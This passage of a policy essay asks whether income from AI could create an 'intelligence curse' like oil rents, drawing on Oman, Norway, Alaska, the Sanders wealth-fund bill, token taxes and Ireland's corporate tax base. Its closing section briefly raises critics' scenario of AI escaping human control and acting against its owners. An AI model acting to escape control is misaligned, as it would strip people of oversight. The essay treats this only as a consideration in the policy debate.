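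Writers on AI sometimes overlook this variety. In *Position*, a paper that calls for research on taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have some poor citizens and many poor foreign workers, but Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the oil-rich Gulf states with small populations all built generous welfare systems. The mistake matters because a theory based only on rulers not needing taxpayers cannot explain why the Gulf's rulers provided for their citizens.

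### Welfare as a response to revolt

Beblawi and other theorists of the rentier state expected oil-rich rulers to keep their people quiet with generous welfare, while formal models of politics in such states predict that rulers will neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog try to explain when each happens. They assume rulers want to stay in power and keep as much of the rent as they safely can. Rulers who face no threat share it with a small group of allies. A mass movement that aims to take over the central government gives them a reason to build schools and clinics, which may win back its supporters. A separatist movement does not, because better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. Large oil rents let a ruler pay for both soldiers and teachers.

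Under Sultan Said, Oman had oil income but provided little welfare. In 1968 he allotted 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people. By then, Marxists were leading a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar and planned to overthrow him and the other Gulf monarchs. When a second group attacked his forces elsewhere in the country in 1970, his son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

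Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. He also kept spending heavily on the army, and in 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

To see whether this happened elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared oil-rich countries that faced such a movement with a statistical estimate of how they would have developed without one. They based the estimate on countries that had faced no such threat, weighted to match each threatened country's earlier record. Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than estimated. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. The researchers found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or in oil states that faced separatists.

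Rebellions do not break out at random, so something else about the threatened countries could explain part of the difference. The result also held only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, although there were few others to study. Bellinger's *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* offers another explanation: oil harms children most under autocrats who do not expect to rule for long and so spend the money on their supporters. This doesn't fit Equatorial Guinea very well, because Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, though he may have expected a coup all along.

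Drago and Laine discuss Eibl and Hertog's work and doubt that AI states could repeat Oman's success, because the ruler would still have no economic reason to invest in people and could return to repression once the danger had passed. They also expect AI to help governments detect almost any threat and cheap armed drones to make uprisings hopeless.

Oman's record counts against the first objection. The rebels were gone by the late 1970s, but the state still provides generous services almost fifty years later. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because withdrawing them would give opponents a cause to unite around. When Omanis protested in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs. But Eibl and Hertog's explanation depends on unrest remaining dangerous to the ruler, so it supports Drago and Laine's second objection. If AI made revolt hopeless, the ruler could safely cut the programmes.

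The size of the payments may matter too. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over oil wealth can prevent conflict if the share is large but trigger it if the share is small.

Even at its best, Oman's arrangement gives citizens no way to dismiss the ruler, who was, in Pettit's terms, a kind master. Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after these threats in oil states as well, so rulers used welfare alongside force.

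### Norway's spending rule

Norway's parliament could dismiss governments, and both men and women could vote, more than fifty years before the country found oil in 1969. Norway also had honest officials and a working income tax before the discovery. The state takes most of the profit from oil through its own shares in the fields and a high tax on the companies. Since 1996 it has put its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, which limits the Dutch disease that large spending at home would cause. Drago and Laine value the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

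Since 2001 a guideline has limited how much Norway's government may take from the fund each year to roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, set at 4% of its value at first and 3% since 2017. If oil brings in an extra $50 billion one year, the government puts the money in the fund and may spend an extra $1.5 billion a year from then on. Without the guideline, it could spend the whole sum at once and promise voters a tax holiday. The extra $1.5 billion is far too little to replace the income tax, so Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and a 25% value added tax on most purchases. In Besley and Persson's model, this keeps the value of public funds high, so the government still has an interest in a good tax office.

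Any majority in parliament could abandon the rule, because it is not in the constitution. It has lasted because the main parties support it and voters can see when a government breaks it. It has become looser in practice as the fund has grown, since 3% of the fund now pays for about a fifth to a quarter of the budget. The economist Martin Bech Holte argued in a 2025 bestseller, *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), that easy money has made Norwegian politicians wasteful. If he is right, the damage so far is limited to poor value for money, and voters can still punish politicians for it.

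Norwegians benefit from the fund through public services rather than personal cheques. They control it by electing the parliament that decides how to spend it.

### Alaska's dividend

*The State Buys In*, by Universal Asset Owners, recounts how Alaska set up its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties go into the fund. In 1980 the state abolished its income tax. Governor Jay Hammond signed the repeal reluctantly and later called it a mistake. He had more faith in a yearly dividend for every resident, which Alaska first paid in 1982. He expected people who received a share of the fund's earnings to defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it. Researchers tested this idea, known as budget ownership, in experiments decades later.

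For a long time it worked as he had hoped. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But after the oil price fell in 2014, the state faced large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, reducing each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the constitution protected the fund's capital but gave nobody a right to a dividend, so the legislature had to approve the money each year like any other spending.

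Alaskans have argued about the size of the dividend ever since, because a larger one leaves less for schools and roads. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of 2026, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The legislature could have brought back the income tax instead of cutting the dividend. The lower house voted to do so in 2017, but the state senate refused. Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every person. If it falls by $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but 1% of an income of $400,000.

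The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend made people stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points. They think some people did work less, but that recipients created jobs for others by spending their dividends locally. The study is reassuring about small payments. But nobody can live on $1,000 or $2,000 a year, so it cannot show what people would do with an income that covered all their needs, or in an economy where machines did the work that local spending paid for.

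### Which features did the work

| | Tax on personal income | Who decides how to use the rent | What citizens get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Parliament | Public services |
| Alaska | Federal only, since 1980 | Elected legislature and governor | Dividend and public services |
| Oman | None so far | The sultan | Public services and government jobs |
| Kuwait | None | The emir, since he suspended parliament in 2024 | Public services and government jobs |

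A national wealth fund is not enough to give citizens control. Kuwait has the oldest such fund and one of the largest, but Kuwaitis could not stop the emir from suspending their parliament. Nauru also had a fund, and its governments wasted it.

Keeping an income tax may have helped Norway, but Alaska remained democratic for more than forty years without a state income tax. Alaskans still pay federal income tax, though, and the federal government polices their politicians. In the 2000s federal prosecutors convicted several Alaskan legislators who had taken bribes from an oil services company while the state was deciding how heavily to tax oil. As in the Brazilian towns, an outside government that did not depend on the local windfall enforced the rules. Alaska therefore shows that part of a country can stay democratic without its own income tax, but it is weaker evidence that a whole country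 can.

The best-supported feature of these societies is that their citizens could already remove the government when the rents arrived. This was true of Norway, Alaska and Botswana, though Botswana was very poor when it found diamonds. In Venezuela, oil came decades before lasting democracy, and the democracy eventually failed. Four cases cannot prove that the order matters, but they fit Masi and colleagues' finding that resource wealth does little harm to tax systems where institutions restrain the ruler. Today's democracies would already have their institutions in place when AI income arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their example does not show whether a democracy could keep control of its rents after most of its people had stopped doing both.

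Some economists want to give citizens of oil states a role like that of taxpayers. Devarajan (2018) finds that oil-rich countries systematically misallocate public spending. He favours paying the oil revenue to citizens and then taxing part of it back to fund the government, so that people would see how much the government took. Sjursen's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since people would not have earned the money. They would also have little to withhold, because a government that controls the payments can deduct the tax first.

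A plan for sharing AI income might therefore give citizens only money, or it might also give them power, in the form of something they could withhold or control.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill that cites Alaska's dividends. It would make companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a national fund, giving the fund half of the company and halving everyone else's stake. Whenever the company later issued more shares, it would have to issue enough to the fund to maintain the fund's half.

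Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But the bill only authorises Congress to take up to about 5% a year from the fund, and lets Congress divide the money between payments and services such as health care and housing. Citizens would have no right to a dividend, so Congress could cut it, as Alaska's governor cut that state's dividend.

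The source of the cash is also unclear. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) argues that the fund cannot both keep its votes and pay the public, because technology companies pay very small dividends and the government would have to sell shares to raise the rest. Under the bill, no payment may require a sale. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Cameron overstates the conflict, since the Saudi state receives enormous dividends from Aramco while keeping control of it. But Aramco is a mature company, and AI companies that paid out their profits would have less to invest, so their shares might be worth less. Cameron adds that a government that took half of the companies to slow them down could not expect them to keep their present value.

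Besides handing out money, the bill would give the fund votes in the companies whose shares it holds. A commission of seven would cast those votes and place its own representatives on the companies' boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, and publish its votes every quarter. With half of the votes, it could block most shareholder decisions.

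Citizens would have no vote in the commission. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do their jobs. But a party that held the presidency and both chambers would choose every name on the lists. The bill would therefore move power from a few companies to elected politicians and their appointees. Citizens would gain from this as long as their votes could still remove those politicians. If their votes stopped counting, the bill would give them nothing new to withhold, and a government with a large income from AI shares would need their taxes less.

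The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Roll Call (2026) reported that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. By August, Sanders was its only sponsor and it was still before the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

### OpenAI's public wealth fund and private accounts

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings and pay them dividends directly (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). OpenAI also suggests moving taxes from work to capital, through higher taxes on companies and large capital gains and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026),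 and the paper doesn't commit the company or any government to anything. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also discussed giving the government some of its shares. Universal Asset Owners cites a report that put the offer at 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. If the government paid out 5% of that sum annually, each American would get about $6 a year. Other companies could contribute too, but none is known to have agreed. Cameron cites a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the plan, while President Trump said in October that he might take a share.

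Income from shares given to the government would not necessarily reach citizens. The United States already owns shares in some companies, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that the income goes to the government with no set purpose. A public fund that only paid dividends would also give people no say over the companies.

According to Axios, Anthropic has proposed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. An account is more secure than a yearly payment, because a government that wanted the money back would have to confiscate property, which courts in most democracies resist. Whether the accounts would also give people control depends on who votes the shares. Most small investors in the United States own shares through index funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Millions of account holders who voted their own shares could have real influence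 over a company, but only if they organised, and many would be tempted to sell.

### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and his co-authors propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay the government ten cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud companies that run the models would check the count, first by testing a model from outside. If that failed, they would apply an average for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect its inner workings. The government where the customer lives would collect the tax, so a country with no AI companies would still receive revenue. Nobody has adopted such a tax, and Irwin and his co-authors ask only that researchers study it.

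The tax would apply to sales to final consumers but not to sales between businesses. This follows standard advice on consumption taxes, but it works against one of the paper's aims, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. A car maker that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax and would no longer pay payroll tax on their wages.

A token tax would mainly raise money for governments. Consumers would pay much of it through higher prices, and de la Cuesta and colleagues suspect that people hardly notice such taxes. Consumers could in theory threaten to withhold the tax by using less AI, but the threat would weaken as they came to depend on AI for food, medicine and light, because they could not go without it for long.

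A tax on data centres gives local people more bargaining power, because data centres need land, water and electricity, which a community can refuse to provide. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that lawmakers in Virginia have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They suggest spending AI tax revenue on inspectors and auditors, which would help citizens learn what the companies are doing. But they warn that companies may seek out the lowest taxes, including abroad. A county that refused a data centre would then lose the revenue while the company built elsewhere, unless other places refused too.

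## Whether income from AI would act like income from oil

Premise 5 is that income from AI affects a government in the same way as income from oil or aid. No government yet receives enough money from AI to test this directly, but researchers can ask whether AI income would share the features that seem to make oil income harmful. Some differences make AI look more dangerous than oil, and others make it look safer.

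### Who would receive the rent

An oil field brings in rent because there are few like it. AI could do an enormous amount of valuable work and still bring in little rent if several companies sold equally good models.

Suppose a model does work worth $100 to a customer and uses $10 of chips and electricity. A company without rivals could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $90 as rent. If three companies compete for the same customer, the price might fall to $12, which leaves $2 for the seller and $88 for the customer. A government that taxed AI profits would then collect very little, even though the AI did the same work. Some of the rent might instead go to the owners of inputs that were still scarce, such as advanced chips or land near a power station.

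Most countries also have no leading AI company. A country that bought its AI abroad would get no rent from it, just as Japan gets no rent from the oil it imports. Japan pays for its oil with cars and machines that its people make. But if AI made people's work nearly worthless, an importing country would have to pay for AI with something else, such as minerals, which a government or a few owners can control.

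The comparison with oil states therefore fits best for countries where AI companies are based or declare their profits. For other countries, foreign aid is the closer comparison.

### Soldiers and officials

A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers, but AI might replace them. The shah of Iran spent heavily from oil income on his army, but in February 1979 its commanders declared it neutral and he lost his throne. A ruler with automated forces would not face this danger, so AI is worse than oil in this respect.

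Replacing officials with AI would probably matter less. Gulf governments already employ far more citizens than they need and keep them on to avoid unrest, so AI would threaten those jobs mainly if it also made unrest harmless to the government.

A ruler with automated police would still depend on the people who built and updated the machines. Those people could refuse to help him or demand a share of power in return. This might restrain him, but it would give power to a few engineers and executives. Other citizens would benefit only if those few took their side.

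### An income that might not end

In most of the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied, democracy scores rose after oil production peaked. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would not go through a similar peak and decline, because a country cannot run out of it.

A country can lose its income from a resource before the resource runs out. By 1900, nitrates and iodine from the northern desert supplied about half of the Chilean government's revenue, according to the sociologist Miguel Centeno. German chemists then learned to make nitrates from air, and the Depression ended most of the trade while plenty of nitrate was still in the ground. Chile's military ruler, Carlos Ibáñez, lost power in 1931. AI companies could similarly lose their income if a rival made a better model. They also have to keep replacing their chips, whereas an oil field can produce for decades.

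AI is still more worrying than nitrates in one respect, because the rent from it could disappear without giving citizens any more power. When a rent from minerals ends, the government needs its people's work and taxes again, which gives them back some bargaining power. If a country's AI companies lost their profits to a foreign rival with better AI, its government would be poorer, but employers would have no more use for its workers than before.

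### Displacement everywhere at once

Every oil state has had neighbours or trading partners that still needed workers. Millions of Venezuelans left their country after 2014, and many supported their families with wages earned abroad. The engineers Chávez dismissed found work in other countries' oilfields. Being able to leave also gives people bargaining power, since a government that drives out its doctors has to manage without them.

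If AI replaced workers in every country within a few years, people under a bad government would have no other country to move to where employers wanted them. Democracies that might have put pressure on a dictatorship could be losing their own taxpayers at the same time. Oil states give little guidance here, because oil never replaced workers worldwide.

Displacement might be much slower in some countries than in others, as it was with earlier technologies. Countries where it came later would then have some time to learn from the others' mistakes.

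### Labour's share of income

Drago and Laine expect most people to lose the ability to support themselves. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a different conclusion about wages, but one that supports much of their argument about power.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models an economy where computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing, and where the supply of computing keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His possible examples include food and energy production, policing and national defence. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some other work, such as hospitality or live entertainment, but no worker can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job.

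In a simplified form of his result, where AI can do all work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of computing in the economy, H is the amount it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

Suppose A is 1 and H is 100.

| Computing (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output lost if half of workers strike |
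|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Total wages stay the same in the table while everything else grows, but in Restrepo's full model they end up higher than before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, they must therefore earn at least that much outside the zone.

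This argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If data centres drove up the price of land and energy, workers in the separate zone could no longer afford to produce what they once did. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if he is right, his result concerns workers' total earnings, and many individuals could earn much less than before.

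In the last row of the table, a government that spent 30% of national income would need 3,000, but taking all wages in tax would raise no more than 100. The government would have to tax the owners of computing or own the computing itself. A strike would achieve very little. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in such a future "we would not be missed".

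People in this model may be comfortable, and could be very comfortable if the state shared out the income from computing, as Restrepo suggests it might. But their work and taxes would give them almost no power to insist on this, which resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but gives no date. Labour still receives more than half of national income in most rich countries.

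### Private owners and state owners

Most of the oil income in studies of the resource curse went to state companies. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argue in *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010) that this explains much of the harm those studies found. They compared five countries with oil or gas that had similar institutions when they left the Soviet Union in 1991: Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

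Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their oil industries under state ownership and control. Officials there could take money from the state company without agreeing on any rules, so they had little reason to build a proper tax system. Russia sold most of its oil industry to private Russian owners in the 1990s. Those owners wanted predictable taxes, and the government wanted reliable revenue. Each needed the other's cooperation, and the tax code Russia adopted in the early 2000s was simpler and clearer than the old one. In Kazakhstan, where foreign companies owned much of the industry, the results were mixed.

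Jones Luong and Weinthal also point out that most research on the resource curse covers decades when state ownership was the norm. Researchers may therefore have blamed oil for the effects of state ownership. This fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil began to protect dictators only after governments had seized the industry.

The leading American AI companies are private and compete with one another, which is a reason to expect less harm from AI income. However, private ownership restrains a government only while something else stops the government from ending it. In Russia, the government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the private oil company Yukos, in 2003, and a state company took over Yukos's main oilfields the following year.

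The bargain in Russia was also between the government and a handful of rich men. Russian elections became less free in the same years that the tax code improved. AI companies could likewise bargain for lower taxes and lighter regulation.

Jones Luong and Weinthal's findings suggest a risk in plans like the Sanders bill, which would put half of each large AI company into public ownership. Public shares could give citizens more of the income from AI but also weaken the bargaining that keeps a tax system accountable. Norway's largely state-owned oil industry suggests that this bargaining need not weaken where institutions are strong.

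### Institutions and tools that oil states lacked

Many of the countries likely to receive AI income have long been democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is probably the strongest reason to think that AI income would do less harm than oil. But voters in those democracies, like Norwegians, mostly went on working and paying taxes, so the study can't show how much of the protection came from votes alone.

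Unlike oil, AI could also help a government to value property, detect tax evasion and keep registers up to date. A government could therefore stop taxing households for twenty years and still know how to start again, provided its AI worked. Citizens could use AI to search a budget of thousands of pages for payments that make no sense. In Blora, information about spending made people in the windfall group as critical as taxpayers.

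These advantages help citizens less than they may seem to. The same AI could help a government find its critics, and the government would have more computing power and data than they did. Knowing where the money went helps only people who can do something about it. A tax office that relied on AI could also stop working if the AI supply failed.

### Ireland's reliance on a few companies

Ireland is a hard case for both sides of the argument. It has been a democracy for about a century, and its government now gets a large part of its revenue from a few foreign companies. Many American technology and drug companies hold patents and software through Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland taxes profits from sales worldwide. Much of this money, like oil rent, depends little on what Irish people produce.

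Forecasts in the *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog, imply that corporation tax will raise about €35 billion in 2026, roughly 23% of all government revenue. According to *More than corporation tax* (Cronin, 2026), foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of corporation tax in 2025.

The three corporate groups that paid the most accounted for about 43% of Ireland's corporation tax that year, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's December assessment, as reported in *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). The council's earlier estimates put the share at 32% in 2017 and 46% in 2024 (Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, 2026). The three are Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, and their corporation tax makes up about a tenth of all the tax Ireland collects, according to the Irish Times (2026).

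The finance department estimates that €18.8 billion of the corporation tax in 2026 is "excess", meaning that activity in the Irish economy cannot explain it. Without this money, Turner reports, the government would have a deficit of almost €11 billion this year and about €20 billion by 2030. The council's chairman, Seamus Coffey, says the government is "building higher on a narrower base". The government still plans to spend about 90% of the corporation tax it expects between 2028 and 2030. It also plans to put €71 billion into savings funds between 2026 and 2030, but it forecasts surpluses of less than €28 billion, so it would have to borrow some of what it saves.

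Some of this looks like a mild case of what happened in oil states. The council reports that revenue excluding the excess has fallen to a low share of national income by historical standards, mainly because taxes on consumption bring in less. In Besley and Persson's model, a windfall weakens other taxes in this way. Government employment has risen 50% since 2014, compared with a typical increase of 9% in OECD countries. Part of the rise may be catching up, since Ireland cut public services hard after the financial crisis and its population has grown quickly.

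Ireland's government has not become less accountable in any obvious way. The state pays a watchdog that publicly criticises its budgets several times a year, though the government often ignores the advice. Voters can also punish a government that wastes a windfall. In the 2000s the state relied heavily on taxes from a property boom. Coffey now sees "clear echoes" of that period, according to The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026). When property prices crashed, tax revenue fell by about a third and Ireland needed international rescue loans. At the 2011 election the main governing party lost about three-quarters of its seats.

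Irish politicians also compete for the votes of people who pay little income tax. The top fifth of employees paid 76% of the income tax and social charge collected through payrolls in 2025. If influence depended mainly on income tax, most Irish workers would have very little. But they also pay other taxes, and the country needs their work.

Companies also have influence over the governments that tax them. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion of unpaid tax from Apple, more than €2,500 for every resident. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, because it thought its reputation among foreign companies was worth more. It lost in 2024 and had to accept the money. Unlike a ruler with an oil field, a government that taxes companies that can leave has to please them, and the companies' interests may differ from those of its citizens.

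Ireland's experience suggests that a democracy can get nearly a quarter of its revenue from a few foreign companies and still answer to its voters. It doesn't show what would happen under AI provision, because the multinationals employ many well-paid people in Ireland, while an AI company might pay as much profit tax and employ hardly anyone. Multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 in every €10 of Irish tax and social insurance, including the taxes on their workers' wages, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026).

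Irish revenue already depends partly on AI. In February the country's fiscal council added to its list of risks the possibility that technology companies' large investments in AI will not pay off.

### How much governments rely on AI income now

Rich countries still raise about half of their tax revenue from work. In 2023, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue in the average OECD country, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. Social security contributions supplied roughly another quarter, judging by what remains after the other main taxes. "About half" slightly overstates the share from work because some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments.

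Company tax supplied 11.9%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Drago and Laine's figure for 2022 was slightly lower, but the OECD's newer data show that the share fell between the two years. With newer figures added, Drago and Laine's yardstick looks like this:

| Place | Source of money | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Average OECD country, 2023 | Company tax | 11.9% |
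| Average of 135 countries and territories, 2023 | Company tax | 17.3% |
| Ireland, 2026 | Company tax | About 23% |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Mining | About a third |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

The first two rows give shares of tax revenue, and the others give shares of all government revenue. The average for 135 countries and territories comes from Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), which gives 12.3% for 2000. Most of the rise since then happened before AI companies earned much, so a growing share of revenue from company tax is not in itself a sign of the intelligence curse.

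Rich countries have recently been moving the other way, raising effective tax rates on work because their governments needed money. The OECD (2025) reports that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 member countries in 2024, and social contributions rose as a share of national income in 26.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much tax governments collect from AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined yearly sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, at about $100 billion by July 2026. If all of that were profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise $21 billion, or about 0.4% of federal revenue. The two companies must actually pay much less, because they spend heavily on chips, electricity and staff. Chip makers and cloud companies probably pay more tax on their AI profits than the developers do.

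The wider economic effect is also small so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Most data centre spending goes on imports. These figures cover construction and share prices, and could change quickly if AI began to replace large numbers of workers. For now, the United States relies on AI income far less than Ireland relies on three companies.

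### Objections to the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo to show that good institutions can prevent the resource curse. Some critics reject the comparison because the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove anything. Norway was peaceful, industrialised and fairly rich when it found oil, while Congo had been through brutal colonial rule, dictatorship and two wars that drew in its neighbours.

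The Congolese example has another weakness. Drago and Laine ask how a country with $24 trillion of untapped minerals can be so poor, but unmined minerals bring in no income. Congo's government is among the poorest in the world per person, even with its mining revenue. The Congolese people could be poor mainly because war and bad government kept the minerals in the ground.

Drago and Laine reply with older research, including Terry Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), which argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, and Centeno's work on Latin America. Centeno describes how Peru used income from guano, bird droppings that Europeans bought as fertiliser, to abolish a head tax in the 1850s without replacing it with a better tax system. These works show that the theory has a serious history, but Peru and the countries in Karl's book have the same problem of hidden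 differences. The Brazilian studies are a better answer because they compare similar towns that received different amounts of money. The objection therefore defeats the example of Norway and Congo, but it does not refute the theory.

Critics also doubt the future that Drago and Laine describe, in which AI does all the work and a few people stay in control of it. If AI could do every job, it could also design weapons. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that improve themselves, and critics see no reason why progress would stop when AI could replace every worker but was still easy to control. On this view, humanity would either lose control of AI or face a world that changed too fast for any elite to settle down and live on rents.

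Drago and Laine answer that they do not expect progress to stop, and that jobs would not come back if AI became more capable still. They accept that the intelligence curse would not matter if uncontrollable AI killed everyone first, but argue that if people kept control, it would matter a great deal which people did. This is reasonable, though it makes their argument depend on solving the problem of controlling AI, which nobody has yet done. The comparison with oil is also limited here, because oil has no aims and cannot act against its owner. Research on oil states therefore provides no evidence about the danger that AI might.

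Other critics think Drago and Laine put too much weight on slow economic forces. A small group might use AI to seize power in a coup, or to manipulate voters and politicians, long before a government's sources of revenue affected how it behaved. The evidence from oil gives this some support, since short-term rises in oil income have no consistent effect on democracy.

In reply, Drago and Laine argue that coups and manipulation become easier once people lose their economic role. The fall of Milošević in 2000 offers some support for this. His attempt to keep power failed partly because coal miners went on strike, and a government that got its electricity from automated mines and power stations would not have needed to negotiate with them. A coup and the public's gradual loss of bargaining power could therefore be parts of the same problem, but they call for different precautions. Broadening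 the tax base might help against the gradual loss over decades, but it would not prevent a coup next year.
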